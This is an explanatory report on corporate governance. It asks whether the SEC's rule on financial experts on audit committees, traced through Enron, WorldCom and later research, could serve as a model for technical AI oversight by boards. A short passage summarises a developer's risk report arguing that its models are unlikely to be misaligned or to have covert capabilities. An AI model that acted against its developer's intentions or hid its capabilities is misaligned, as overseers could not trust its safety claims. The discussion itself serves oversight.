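# Audit committee financial expert rules as a template for AI technical oversight

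## How boards check management, and what AI developers claim about safety

Since 2003, companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to disclose whether their board's audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, explain why. An audit committee is the group of independent directors that oversees a company's financial reporting and the outside auditor who examines it. The same reforms gave audit committees the power to hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish claims about the models' safety, and checking those claims also takes specialist knowledge. Would similar rules help their directors check them? The AI version would combine a publicly named director who has technical expertise in AI with outside technical advisers whom the directors choose.

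### What a board does, and what it depends on

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board picks the chief executive and other senior managers, sets their pay, reviews the company's strategy and oversees its accounts. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs the many US companies incorporated in that state, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. In a large company, the board nearly always directs others. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*.

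Some directors are also managers, and the chief executive usually has a seat. An independent director is not part of management and has no ties to the company that the applicable rule forbids. The two big US exchanges, the NYSE and Nasdaq, require a majority of independent directors, according to *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a chart of the rules by the law firm Weil. Nasdaq's rules now apply to Anthropic, a leading AI developer, whose shares began trading there on November 19, 2026, as Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Newly listed companies may phase in some of the requirements.

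Boards do most of their detailed work in committees, which are small groups of directors to whom the full board can delegate most of its powers. The energy company Enron had five in 2001: executive, finance, audit, compensation and nominating. Enron is also a well-documented example of how little time directors have, because the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations interviewed 13 of them after the company collapsed and read the minutes of their meetings. Its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), describes a board that normally met five times a year. Board and committee meetings each lasted an hour or two. A typical director sat on three committees and spent between two hours and two days preparing for each round of meetings. Managers supplied the briefing papers and gave most of the presentations. Enron had more than 20,000 employees, and its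 directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen of its senior officers.

That timetable was not scandalous. Herbert Winokur, who had chaired the finance committee, told the Senate that a director's role is by nature a "part-time job", and he was right. The Delaware Code allows for this by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers and employees tell them, or on an outside expert whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. Under that provision, a director who accepts management's slides in good faith is about as safe as one who gets a second opinion.

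### Enron and WorldCom

Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. It had made its finances look better than they were by moving assets to affiliated companies that did not appear in its financial statements. By October 2000 those affiliates held about $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets that Enron counted as its own. The directors said in their defence that management and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had hidden the problems from them.

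The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected most of that defence. Its strongest evidence came from a 90-minute audit committee meeting in London in February 1999. Andersen gave the directors a one-page sheet that graded Enron's accounting issues high, medium or low for risk, and every issue had at least one "high". Its partners said some of the practices pushed the limits of what was acceptable. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

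The chairman of Enron's audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school, and another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. Still, Jaedicke's account of the briefings deserves serious consideration. He testified that when the committee asked Andersen privately how it felt about the transactions, Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them. Andersen had reasons to sound comfortable, since it sold Enron consulting and internal audit work as well as the outside audit. In February 2001, 14 of its senior partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. The directors also had reasons not to press Andersen. The subcommittee found financial ties between several of them and Enron, which paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the average at large US companies.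 Charles Elson, a governance scholar who testified at the hearing, thought that a warning like Andersen's might have called for a third party to evaluate the accounting.

Finance staff at WorldCom, a telephone company, made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002, largely by understating the cost of carrying calls. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, the findings of three new directors whom the board had asked to investigate, concluded that the old board did not know. Its briefing papers contained nothing that should have alerted it, because the fraud was meant to keep reported costs looking normal. But the board was so "passive and reliant" on the chief executive and the chief financial officer that it had little chance of finding out. The audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year.

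The auditor, Andersen again, was supposed to be the board's independent source of information. WorldCom's managers turned down Andersen's requests to speak to some employees, altered documents before handing them over and repeatedly refused it access to the computerized general ledger, the master record of the company's accounts. Andersen did not report these obstacles to the audit committee, and it also withheld the fact that it rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client. The company's internal auditors used the same ledger to uncover the fraud in the spring of 2002.

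Enron's audit committee did nothing with its expertise or the warnings it received, while WorldCom's had neither expertise nor warnings. Beresford and colleagues write that WorldCom's committee needed energy and a much greater commitment of time as well as expertise. An accountant on the committee could probably have done little in three hours a year with management's slides.

Congress had been holding hearings on Enron for months when WorldCom disclosed on June 25, 2002, that its accounts were false. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* describes how the hearings examined the auditors and accounting rules as well as the board. About two weeks after WorldCom's disclosure, the Senate subcommittee recommended that the chair of every listed company's audit committee have accounting or financial management expertise, and that the committee hire and fire the outside auditor. Before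 the end of July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which included versions of both recommendations. Section 407 led to the disclosure rule on financial experts, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted in 2003. Section 301 put the auditor under the audit committee and gave the committee power to hire advisers. The Act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines audit firms.

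### What an AI developer claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Frontier developers usually release a model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested the model and what they concluded. The conclusions that matter here are safety claims. The developer claims either that the model lacks some dangerous capability, or that it may have the capability but the developer's protections keep the risk acceptable.

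The evidence for such a claim comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes an evaluation of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. Anthropic ran it on a version of the model with reduced safety training, because a refusal to take part shows little about the model's ability.

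A developer sets a capability threshold in advance to mark the point at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above the first threshold and below the second, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty".

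Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with a safeguard that sends queries on certain risky topics to a less capable model, according to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catches harmless requests.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers set thresholds in pairs. If a model's measured capability passes one threshold, the measured effectiveness of its safeguards must pass another. The two are linked by a risk tolerance, the amount of risk the developer has committed not to exceed. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The tolerance and the capability threshold together determine how strong the safeguards must be at minimum.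 In aviation, the regulator sets the tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, so outsiders had to guess it from the safeguards each company chose.

A safety claim is usually a judgment based on many tests rather than a single score. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had led the company to the same conclusion about that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also makes an argument about misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. It sets out the argument in eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong. The first claim is that the models are unlikely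 to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that they might have stronger ones than the company believes. This frankness is commendable, but a director who wants to test the conclusion still has to decide which claims it depends on most.

### How far the analogy goes

A safety claim is like a financial statement in that management prepares it, outsiders rely on it, and management benefits if it looks good. The other parts of the system for preparing and checking financial statements also have AI equivalents, but some are much more developed than others. In the table, "AI technical expert" means a director whom a company would name under an AI version of the financial expert rule.

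| Financial reporting | AI counterpart | Settled on the AI side? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Safety claims | Partly: developers publish them, each in its own form |
| Accounting standards | Evaluation standards | No |
| Outside auditor | Outside evaluator | No: evaluators exist, but largely on terms they negotiate with the developer |
| Audit committee financial expert | AI technical expert | No: a working label, not a legal title |

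The second row may matter most. Andersen could tell Enron's directors that a practice was close to the edge because it could compare the practice with generally accepted accounting principles, which Enron had not written. AI developers mostly set their own standards. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists updates to two of the company's own thresholds since the previous edition, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Either change may well be an improvement, but a director has no outside standard to judge it by.

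METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own assessment. The weak point is the terms on which outside evaluators work. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that standards for such work were only starting to form, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. That is a demanding test, since WorldCom's managers deceived a financial auditor with a century of professional practice behind it. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, and want boards to receive full audit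 reports even where the public gets a redacted version.

AI safety claims can also come more often than financial reports, which companies issue quarterly and annually. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, issued system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and released the models described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. It therefore published at least four sets of safety claims in five months, while a board that met as often as Enron's would have held about two regular meetings.

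The accounting reforms offer directors two kinds of help, and either could work without the other. An expert seat gives the board a member who can tell a strong evaluation from a weak one and knows what to ask next. Enron is a reason for doubt, since the chair of its audit committee had taught accounting. Adviser authority lets the board hire outside specialists at the company's expense. They answer to the board and have the working hours that a part-time director lacks. WorldCom is the warning here, because an outside specialist is not much use if management can refuse access to the ledger. Does either reform make directors better at catching a bad claim?

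## The financial expert disclosure rule, clause by clause

Congress ordered the financial expert disclosure in Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which is fewer than 300 words long in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It left the SEC to define "financial expert" and gave it a list of qualifications to "consider". The SEC adopted the rule on January 23, 2003, three days before the 180-day deadline Congress had set.

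The SEC (2003) published the rule and its reasons in *Disclosure Required by Sections 406 and 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which lawyers often cite by its release number, 33-8177. The rule is now Item 407(d)(5) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. The item number matches Section 407 of the Act only by coincidence, since the SEC first numbered the item 401(h) and moved it in 2006.

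### What a company has to disclose

The rule covers nearly every company that files annual reports with the SEC, including some whose shares are not traded on an exchange. The full board must decide whether any member of the audit committee meets the SEC's definition of a financial expert. If someone does, the company must name that person in its annual report and state whether he or she is independent of management. A company without an expert can comply by saying so and explaining why, an approach lawyers call "disclose or explain."

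The SEC requires a board to decide whether its audit committee has a financial expert, so the board can't just list members' qualifications and let readers judge. Once it finds that one member is an expert, it can't report that it has none, but it doesn't have to assess the others. A company without an expert can soften that disclosure by describing which parts of the definition its members meet. In a correction that March, the SEC (2003) confirmed that companies need to make the disclosure only in the annual report. It expected this disclosure and a companion one about ethics codes to take a company about an hour a year in total.

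Section 407 does not mention the expert's name or independence. The SEC added both to the required disclosures, over the objections of many companies. It dropped a plan to make companies disclose how many experts they had, but it kept the name, partly because it thought the name would become public anyway and partly so that investors could consider it when they voted for directors. The independence disclosure matters most at unlisted companies, because section 301 of the Act already requires every audit committee member at a listed company to be independent.

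### The five attributes and the four routes

An audit committee financial expert is a person with all five of these attributes:

1. An understanding of generally accepted accounting principles and of financial statements.
2. The ability to assess how those principles apply, in general, to estimates, accruals and reserves. These figures depend heavily on management's judgment. An example is the amount a company sets aside for customers who won't pay.
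3. Experience preparing, auditing, analyzing or evaluating financial statements about as broad and complex as the company's own, or actively supervising people who do that work.
4. An understanding of internal controls over financial reporting, which are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.
5. An understanding of what an audit committee does.

The second attribute covers accruals, where WorldCom made some of its false entries. The company kept these accruals for bills it expected from other telephone companies.

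The rule also lists four ways a person may acquire the attributes. The first is education and experience as a finance chief, chief accounting officer, controller, public accountant or auditor, or in a similar job. The second is experience actively supervising someone in one of those jobs. The third is experience overseeing or assessing how companies or accountants prepare, audit or evaluate financial statements. The SEC had in mind people such as bank and insurance supervisors. The fourth is "other relevant experience", which is nearly open-ended. A company that relies on it must briefly list the experience, and the SEC added that expertise should come from experience, not merely from education.

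A board can't name someone a financial expert just because she has held a certain position, such as auditor or audit committee member, and it should consider any disciplinary record. But the decision belongs to the board, and the SEC expected courts to review it under state-law principles such as the business judgment rule. Under that rule, judges defer to directors who decide in good faith and on reasonable information, so in practice boards have wide discretion.

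Enron could probably have named Lord Wakeham, the chartered accountant on its audit committee, as its financial expert under this definition. Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, is a less clear case because he had taught accounting rather than practised it, but a broad reading of "other relevant experience" might have included him. Disclosing whether Wakeham was independent would have been more awkward, because Enron paid him consulting fees.

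### How the SEC widened the definition

The version the SEC proposed in October 2002 was much narrower. The SEC received more than 200 comment letters on the proposal, which also covered two other sections of the Act, and the definition of a financial expert drew more comments than any other topic. Most commenters who addressed the definition thought it was too restrictive.

| Subject | Proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
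|---|---|---|
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience applying accounting principles to ones comparable to the company's | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
| Financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing them | Experience preparing, auditing, analyzing or evaluating them, or actively supervising people who do |
| Internal controls | Experience | Understanding |
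| Source of the expertise | Mainly finance and accounting posts at companies that report to the SEC | Any of the four routes, at any kind of company |

Small companies feared that they could not attract anyone who qualified. Some corporations told the SEC that their audit committees were already exemplary, although no current member would qualify. The SEC replied that Congress had not passed the Act "to perpetuate the status quo", and that if some companies had to recruit a new director, that was consistent with the Act's purpose.

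Commenters also objected to the idea itself. Several pointed out that an audit committee oversees the accounts and does not prepare them, so technical accounting skill might be the wrong thing to ask for. A few argued that the committee needed no expert of its own because it could hire one whenever it wanted. This is a serious argument, and it is also relevant to any AI version of the rule. The SEC could not accept it, though, because Congress had ordered the expert disclosure and given committees the power to hire advisers in the same Act.

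The objection about competitors seems to have done the most to change the second attribute. Some industries, such as insurance and oil in the commenters' examples, account for reserves in unusual ways, and the people who know those methods well tend to work for rival firms. Under the proposed wording, a company might have had to either recruit from a competitor or disclose that it had no expert. The SEC settled for a general ability to assess the accounting, reasoning that a director with that background could handle industry-specific rules as they came up. Frontier AI developers could expect the same problem from a narrow definition, since specialists in their field also mostly work for rival developers.

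On the third attribute, critics persuaded the SEC that a person can know financial statements well without having prepared or audited one. Investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts read them closely, often with "a healthy dose of skepticism", which is useful in a director who must question management and the auditor. The SEC also allowed supervisors to qualify, but only those who help work through the accounting issues. It refused to presume that a chief executive qualifies.

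The SEC insisted that one person have all five attributes. Some commenters wanted to let committee members have the attributes collectively, and others wanted the expert to need only some of them. The SEC rejected the first proposal because the statute refers to "at least 1 member" who is an expert. It rejected the second because, it said, Congress had obviously thought each item on its list important. Yet that list includes experience in applying accounting principles to estimates, in preparing or auditing statements, and with internal controls. The final rule requires experience only with statements, and that experience need not be in preparing or auditing them. The SEC thus treated the word "consider" as permission to weaken the items on Congress's list, but not to drop any.

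The compromise was reasonable for small companies, which had the most trouble finding accountants willing to serve, but it made the label less informative. Investors can't tell from it whether a company's financial expert is a former audit partner or someone who has spent a career investing in start-ups.

### The safe harbor

Many commenters worried that naming the expert would single that person out in shareholder lawsuits. Judges might expect more of a director whom the company had publicly called an expert, and good candidates might then refuse the job. The SEC responded with a safe harbor, a provision that protects people from liability in defined circumstances.

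Under the safe harbor, being named the audit committee's financial expert does not make a director an "expert" for section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 or for any other legal purpose. Section 11 lets investors sue over false statements in a registration statement, the document a company files when it sells securities to the public. An expert, such as the auditor who certifies the accounts, is liable for the part he or she certified, and ordinary directors can rely on that part unless they had reason to doubt it. If the law counted the financial expert as an expert in this sense, that director would have to investigate the accounts more thoroughly than the other directors, who could then rely on that work.

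Under the rest of the provision, the designation does not increase the named director's duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's. The other committee members therefore cannot treat the accounts as one colleague's problem. The SEC found no sign that Congress had meant section 407 to change any director's liability, and thought that audit committees would work worse if courts decided otherwise.

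The safe harbor protects a director from added liability for being named the expert, but it may not protect him from liability based on what he knows. Directors' basic duties come from state law, and in *In re Emerging Communications* (2004) the Delaware Court of Chancery held a director liable for approving an unfair buyout price partly because his background in finance and telecommunications gave him good reason to know that the price was too low. The ruling did not depend on an audit committee designation, but it suggests that a director with real expertise can face more liability than the others, whether or not the annual report names him as an expert. Another drawback of the safe harbor is that it gives the named expert no extra legal reason to use his expertise, and Enron's audit committee is a reason to worry about that.

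### Three candidates

Suppose a large listed technology company is considering three people for the role of financial expert. The first was chief financial officer of another listed company for eight years. The second has been a partner in a venture capital firm for fifteen years. The third is a professor of computer science who has run a big university laboratory and taken a short course in corporate finance.

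| Attribute | Former finance chief | Venture investor | Computer scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and statements | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, after study |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Yes | Probably | No |
| Work with comparable statements | Yes, if her old company was complex enough | Depends on what he did himself | No |
| Internal controls | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Audit committee functions | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, after study |

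The finance chief would also have passed under the October 2002 proposal. She prepared the accounts, ran the controls and reported to an audit committee every quarter. The board only needs to check scale. If her old company sold a single product in one country, and the board's company has foreign subsidiaries and billions of dollars in long-term leases, her experience may fall short of the breadth and complexity that the third attribute requires. She does not need to have worked in the same industry.

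The October proposal would almost certainly have excluded the investor, who has never prepared or audited a set of accounts. The SEC changed the third attribute with people like him in mind, but he might still not qualify. If he analysed companies' accounts himself before investing, he has the right kind of experience. A partner who backs founders on instinct and leaves the analysis to junior staff does not, unless he worked through the accounting questions with them. Start-up accounts are also simpler than those of a large listed company, and many start-ups have few internal controls to learn from. A cautious board would hesitate to name him, though a less cautious one could do so under "other relevant experience", list his years as an investor and be fairly safe from challenge. If his firm owns a large share of the company, the board would also have to consider whether he counts as independent.

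The computer scientist does not qualify, and more study would not help her much, because the SEC wanted expertise that comes from experience. Her laboratory's budget doesn't help either, because someone else kept the books and signing off on them is not active supervision. She would have the same problem if she had founded and run a listed software company but left the accounts to others. At an AI developer, she might be the only one of the three who could follow a system card, but that ability doesn't count under the definition.

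If the company appointed the investor and the scientist and decided that neither had all five attributes, it would have to disclose that it has no expert. It could add that the investor has three or four of the five.

### What the stock exchanges require

The exchanges have their own mandatory rules on financial skill. Nasdaq's Rule 5605(c)(2) requires every member of the audit committee to be able to read and understand basic financial statements when they join. Section 303A.07 of the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* requires every member to be financially literate, as the board interprets the term, but lets a new member learn within a reasonable time. The computer scientist could therefore join the audit committee of an NYSE-listed company and learn afterwards, but at a Nasdaq-listed company she would have to be able to read financial statements before she joined.

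Both exchanges also require at least one member to meet a higher standard. The NYSE requires accounting or related financial management expertise, and the board again interprets the phrase. Nasdaq requires a background that makes the member financially sophisticated, such as past employment in finance, an accounting certificate or service as a chief executive responsible for overseeing finances. A person who meets the SEC's definition is presumed to qualify under both sets of rules. A person who qualifies under an exchange's rules is not presumed to meet the SEC's definition, and many former chief executives would meet Nasdaq's standard but lack the SEC's third attribute.

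A listed company can comply with every exchange rule and still report that it has no audit committee financial expert. The SEC defines the expert more strictly but doesn't require companies to have one, while the exchanges require a committee member who meets an easier test and can ultimately delist a company that doesn't comply. People often describe the SEC's rule as if it required an expert, which could mislead anyone who wants to copy the model.

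### The SEC's review of Regulation S-K

The SEC began reviewing Regulation S-K in May 2025, starting with executive pay, and announced in January 2026 that it meant to reform the whole regulation, according to Taft Stettinius & Hollister's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The review has not changed the financial expert item so far, but one proposal would let many more companies skip it for a year.

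The SEC released that proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), on May 19. Smaller companies, about 44% of the total, may already leave the expert disclosure out of their first annual report. The SEC would extend this exemption to about 81% of companies, and to every newly listed company of any size. It would cover even Anthropic if the rule took effect before the company's first annual report was due. Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) notes that the relief is for the first year only, so later reports would still need the disclosure. The SEC took comments until July 20, and its subsequent agenda, described in BCLP's *SEC 2026 Regulatory Agenda Continues Focus on Easing Disclosure Requirements* (2026), gave no date for a final rule. A separate SEC proposal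 of November 13, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend several items of Regulation S-K but not Item 407.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins dislikes disclose-or-explain rules in general. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he called them "regulation by shaming". He argued that a company will often form the committee or adopt the policy, whether or not it suits the business, because explaining its absence looks bad. He is right about how the pressure works. The SEC itself accepted in 2003 that admitting to having no expert could harm a company, and gave companies a few extra months to comply for that reason. Whether this pressure is bad depends on whether having an expert is useful.

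Atkins made an exception for disclosures that Congress has ordered, and cited section 407 as an example in a footnote. That gives the item some protection from another idea in the review. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, reported in July that some commenters want a general exemption that would let companies omit anything immaterial (unimportant to a reasonable investor), even where Regulation S-K specifically requires it. A company might then argue that its lack of an expert was immaterial. But the SEC must by statute require the disclosure from each company, so it would probably have to exclude the item from the exemption.

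The SEC has more freedom with the parts it added itself. Without new legislation, it could stop requiring companies to name the expert or disclose whether the expert is independent, or it could loosen the five attributes again. No statute would require an AI expert rule that the SEC wrote on its own, so Atkins's argument would apply to it in full.

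## What studies found about financial experts on audit committees

Before the SEC's rule took effect, some companies had accountants on their audit committees and others did not, so researchers could compare the two groups. Companies with experts generally have to correct their accounts less often, and their share prices generally rise when an accountant joins the committee. It is much less clear that the experts cause these results, and several studies find that expertise does little good on a committee that can't stand up to the chief executive.

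### Share prices and restatements

Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied how investors reacted to 702 new outside directors who joined audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect. They measured each company's abnormal return, the part of its share-price change that the whole market's movement doesn't explain, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose on average when the new director was an accounting expert, but did not react to directors with other financial expertise. *CFO* magazine put the average premium at 1.3%, or $13 million for a company worth $1 billion.

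The split roughly matches the SEC's move from a narrow definition to a broad one, and investors seem to have valued only the experts who met the narrow one. The gains came mostly from companies that already had fairly strong governance, which DeFond and colleagues suggest are better able to use an expert.

A smaller study, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, also found that stock prices rose when new members had financial expertise. It covered 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, mostly by small Nasdaq companies, which may have publicized only the appointments they were proud of.

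A rise in share price shows what investors expected of a director, and they could have been wrong. They may also have been reacting to what the appointment revealed about the company, since managers with something to hide would rather not appoint an accountant. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reports that Defond and colleagues found only weak evidence that investors were responding to the prospect of better monitoring rather than to a signal of quality.

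Restatements are closer to what the rule was meant to prevent. A company restates its earnings when it admits that figures it has already published were wrong. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Agrawal and Chadha (2003) paired each of 159 US companies that restated in 2000 or 2001 with a company of similar market value in the same industry that had not. They left out technical restatements, such as those that follow a merger. They defined expertise fairly narrowly. An expert had to be an independent director who either held an accounting or financial analyst's qualification or had worked in corporate finance, for example as a finance chief or treasurer.

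Agrawal and Chadha found that 33% of the companies that did not restate their earnings had a director with financial expertise on the audit committee, compared with 15% of those that did. After they adjusted for company size and past performance, having an expert on the committee was associated with a probability of restatement about 22 percentage points lower.

Agrawal and Chadha chose their sample so that half the companies had restated. Restatements are far rarer among companies in general, so the 22 points don't measure how much an expert lowers a typical company's chance of restating. They apply to a pair of similar companies, exactly one of which restated. Without other information, each company has a 50% chance of being the one that restated. If only one of them has an expert, that company's chance drops to about 28%, which is still a large difference.

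Agrawal and Chadha's results suggest that having a financial expert on the audit committee helps. They had allowed for the possibility that it makes things worse, because the other members might relax and leave the accounts to the expert. They found no link between restatements and the independence of the audit committee, but independent directors already filled about 94% of the seats in both groups, which left little room for a difference.

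### Which kind of expertise

Restatements are too rare for many purposes, so much of the later research uses accruals. A company's profit includes sales that customers haven't paid for yet and costs that the company hasn't paid yet. These entries, called accruals, depend on judgment, and managers can use them to shift profit from one year to another. Researchers estimate a company's normal accruals from its size, sales growth, and plant and equipment, based on how accruals relate to these factors at other companies in the industry that year. They count the difference between actual and estimated accruals as abnormal, and treat large abnormal accruals as a sign that managers are shaping the results. The measure is noisy, since a company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons. A related measure, accruals quality, is how closely accruals match the cash that comes in and goes out.

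Dhaliwal, Naiker and Navissi (2010), in *The association between accruals quality and the characteristics of accounting experts*, used 770 observations from after the Act. They sorted experts into those with accounting experience, those with finance experience (such as analysts and investment bankers), and those who had supervised accountants (such as former chief executives). Accounting experts were associated with higher accruals quality, and Coates and Srinivasan report that this was especially so for those with short tenures and few other directorships.

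Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, used the same three categories on a much larger sample of 29,074 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) from 2001 to 2008. They identified accounting irregularities from government enforcement actions for fraud or other intentional misconduct and from settled shareholder lawsuits. Their results on the type of expertise are inconsistent with the earlier ones.

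| Study | Outcome | Accounting | Finance | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defond and colleagues | Share-price reaction | Positive | None | None |
| Dhaliwal and colleagues | Accruals quality | Better | Adds to the benefit of accounting experts | Adds nothing to the other two |
| Badolato and colleagues | Irregularities | No clear link | No clear link | Fewer, but only on high-status committees |

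One possible explanation is that the outcomes call for different skills. It takes an accountant to judge whether an estimate of bad debts is reasonable, but stopping a chief executive who is determined to mislead investors may take someone who has been a chief executive and isn't intimidated by one. If so, neither the SEC's narrow definition nor its broad one was entirely right, and a committee could benefit from having both kinds of people.

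### Status and powerful chief executives

Badolato and colleagues' paper is mainly about status. They scored audit committee members on the number of other public company boards they sat on, the number of private company boards, and the number of degrees they had from elite universities. A committee had high relative status if its lead over the chief executive and finance chief was larger than typical on all three measures. This is a crude measure of whether managers will take a director seriously, but outsiders can observe it.

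Expertise by itself had no detectable link with irregularities. Where a committee had both expertise and high relative status, the chance of an irregularity in a given year was about half a percentage point lower, compared with an average of 2.8%. In a smaller sample of mostly larger companies, the difference was 1.3 points. Honest accounting errors showed no such pattern, which supports the idea that status matters when directors and managers are in conflict and suggests that it doesn't help directors spot mistakes.

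Badolato and colleagues calculated the half-point decrease by adding a 2.1-point increase associated with status to a 2.6-point decrease associated with the combination of status and expertise. They measured expertise as the share of members who are experts, so the sum appears to describe a committee made up entirely of experts. The benefit may be smaller or absent on an ordinary committee, where a little over half the members counted as experts.

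Their description of how committees changed is better supported. Between 2001 and 2008, the average share of members with financial expertise rose from 49% to 60%, while committees' status fell relative to management's. Committees stayed about the same size, so companies seem to have replaced well-connected directors with accountants and finance specialists. The push for expertise may have reduced some committees' authority.

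In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) combined ten characteristics of each chief executive into an index of power and counted weaknesses in companies' internal controls. When the chief executive had little power, companies with more expertise on the audit committee had fewer weaknesses. This link faded steadily as the chief executive's power rose and disappeared at high levels. Every committee in the sample was fully independent, so formal independence did not prevent this.

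Powerful chief executives can also influence who gets onto the committee. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) examined 21,039 firm-years from 2006 to 2017, when the rule was well established. The average company had a 13% chance of appointing an accounting expert to its audit committee. That chance was 23% lower, or about 10%, when the chief executive was fairly strong (the 75th percentile of the paper's index of CEO power) rather than fairly weak (the 25th).

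When companies with powerful chief executives did have accounting experts, those experts tended to be less experienced, lower in status, or socially tied to the chief executive. The more effective experts at these companies were also less likely to chair the audit committee. The Act keeps chief executives off the nominating committee, which picks new directors, but Bedford and colleagues found that a chief executive's social ties to its members were an important part of the pattern. They cite earlier interviews in which 73% of directors said that chief executives influence the choice of audit committee members.

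The experts themselves might be avoiding domineering bosses, which would produce the same numbers. Bedford and colleagues checked whether experts left such companies more often or demanded more pay to join them, and found no sign of either. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because researchers can't observe the invitations that experts turn down.

Lisic and colleagues report that the chief executive's involvement in selecting directors does not explain their result. A powerful chief executive may therefore weaken a committee both by influencing who joins it and by obstructing the experts already on it. WorldCom's managers similarly obstructed Andersen when they refused it access to the ledger.

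### Why it is hard to show that experts cause better accounts

The basic problem with nearly all the research is that companies choose their experts. An honest, well-run company, which would have had good accounts anyway, has less to fear from an accountant on the board and may appoint one partly to advertise its honesty.

Agrawal and Chadha tried to test for this. They reasoned that if good management explained both the experts and the clean accounts, companies with experts should also have been more profitable, but those companies were not. However, profitability is a poor measure of honesty, since Enron looked very successful until shortly before it collapsed.

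A better test compares the same companies before and after an expert joins. In *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, Rich (2009) studied 1,590 audit committee appointments from 2003 to 2005 and found no average change in the quality of financial reporting after an accounting expert joined. The change was more favorable at companies with strong governance than at those with weak governance, and quality did improve at strongly governed companies appointing their first accounting expert. The average result is some of the best evidence against the simple claim that adding an expert improves reporting, because comparing each company with itself removes much of the permanent difference between companies with experts and those without. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies also choose when to appoint an expert and may do so when they expect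 trouble.

Rich's result for well-governed companies agrees with that of Defond and colleagues. *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2006) found nearly the reverse: experts were associated with less earnings manipulation at companies where other governance was weak. An expert might need good governance to be effective, or might make up for the lack of it. The research does not show which is more common.

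The rule then removed much of the comparison group. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart showing that 21% of S&P 500 boards identified a financial expert in 2003 and 91% did in 2004. Some of that increase was relabeling, because companies had not previously needed to call anyone an expert. But companies also recruited new directors, since nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees were also new to the board.

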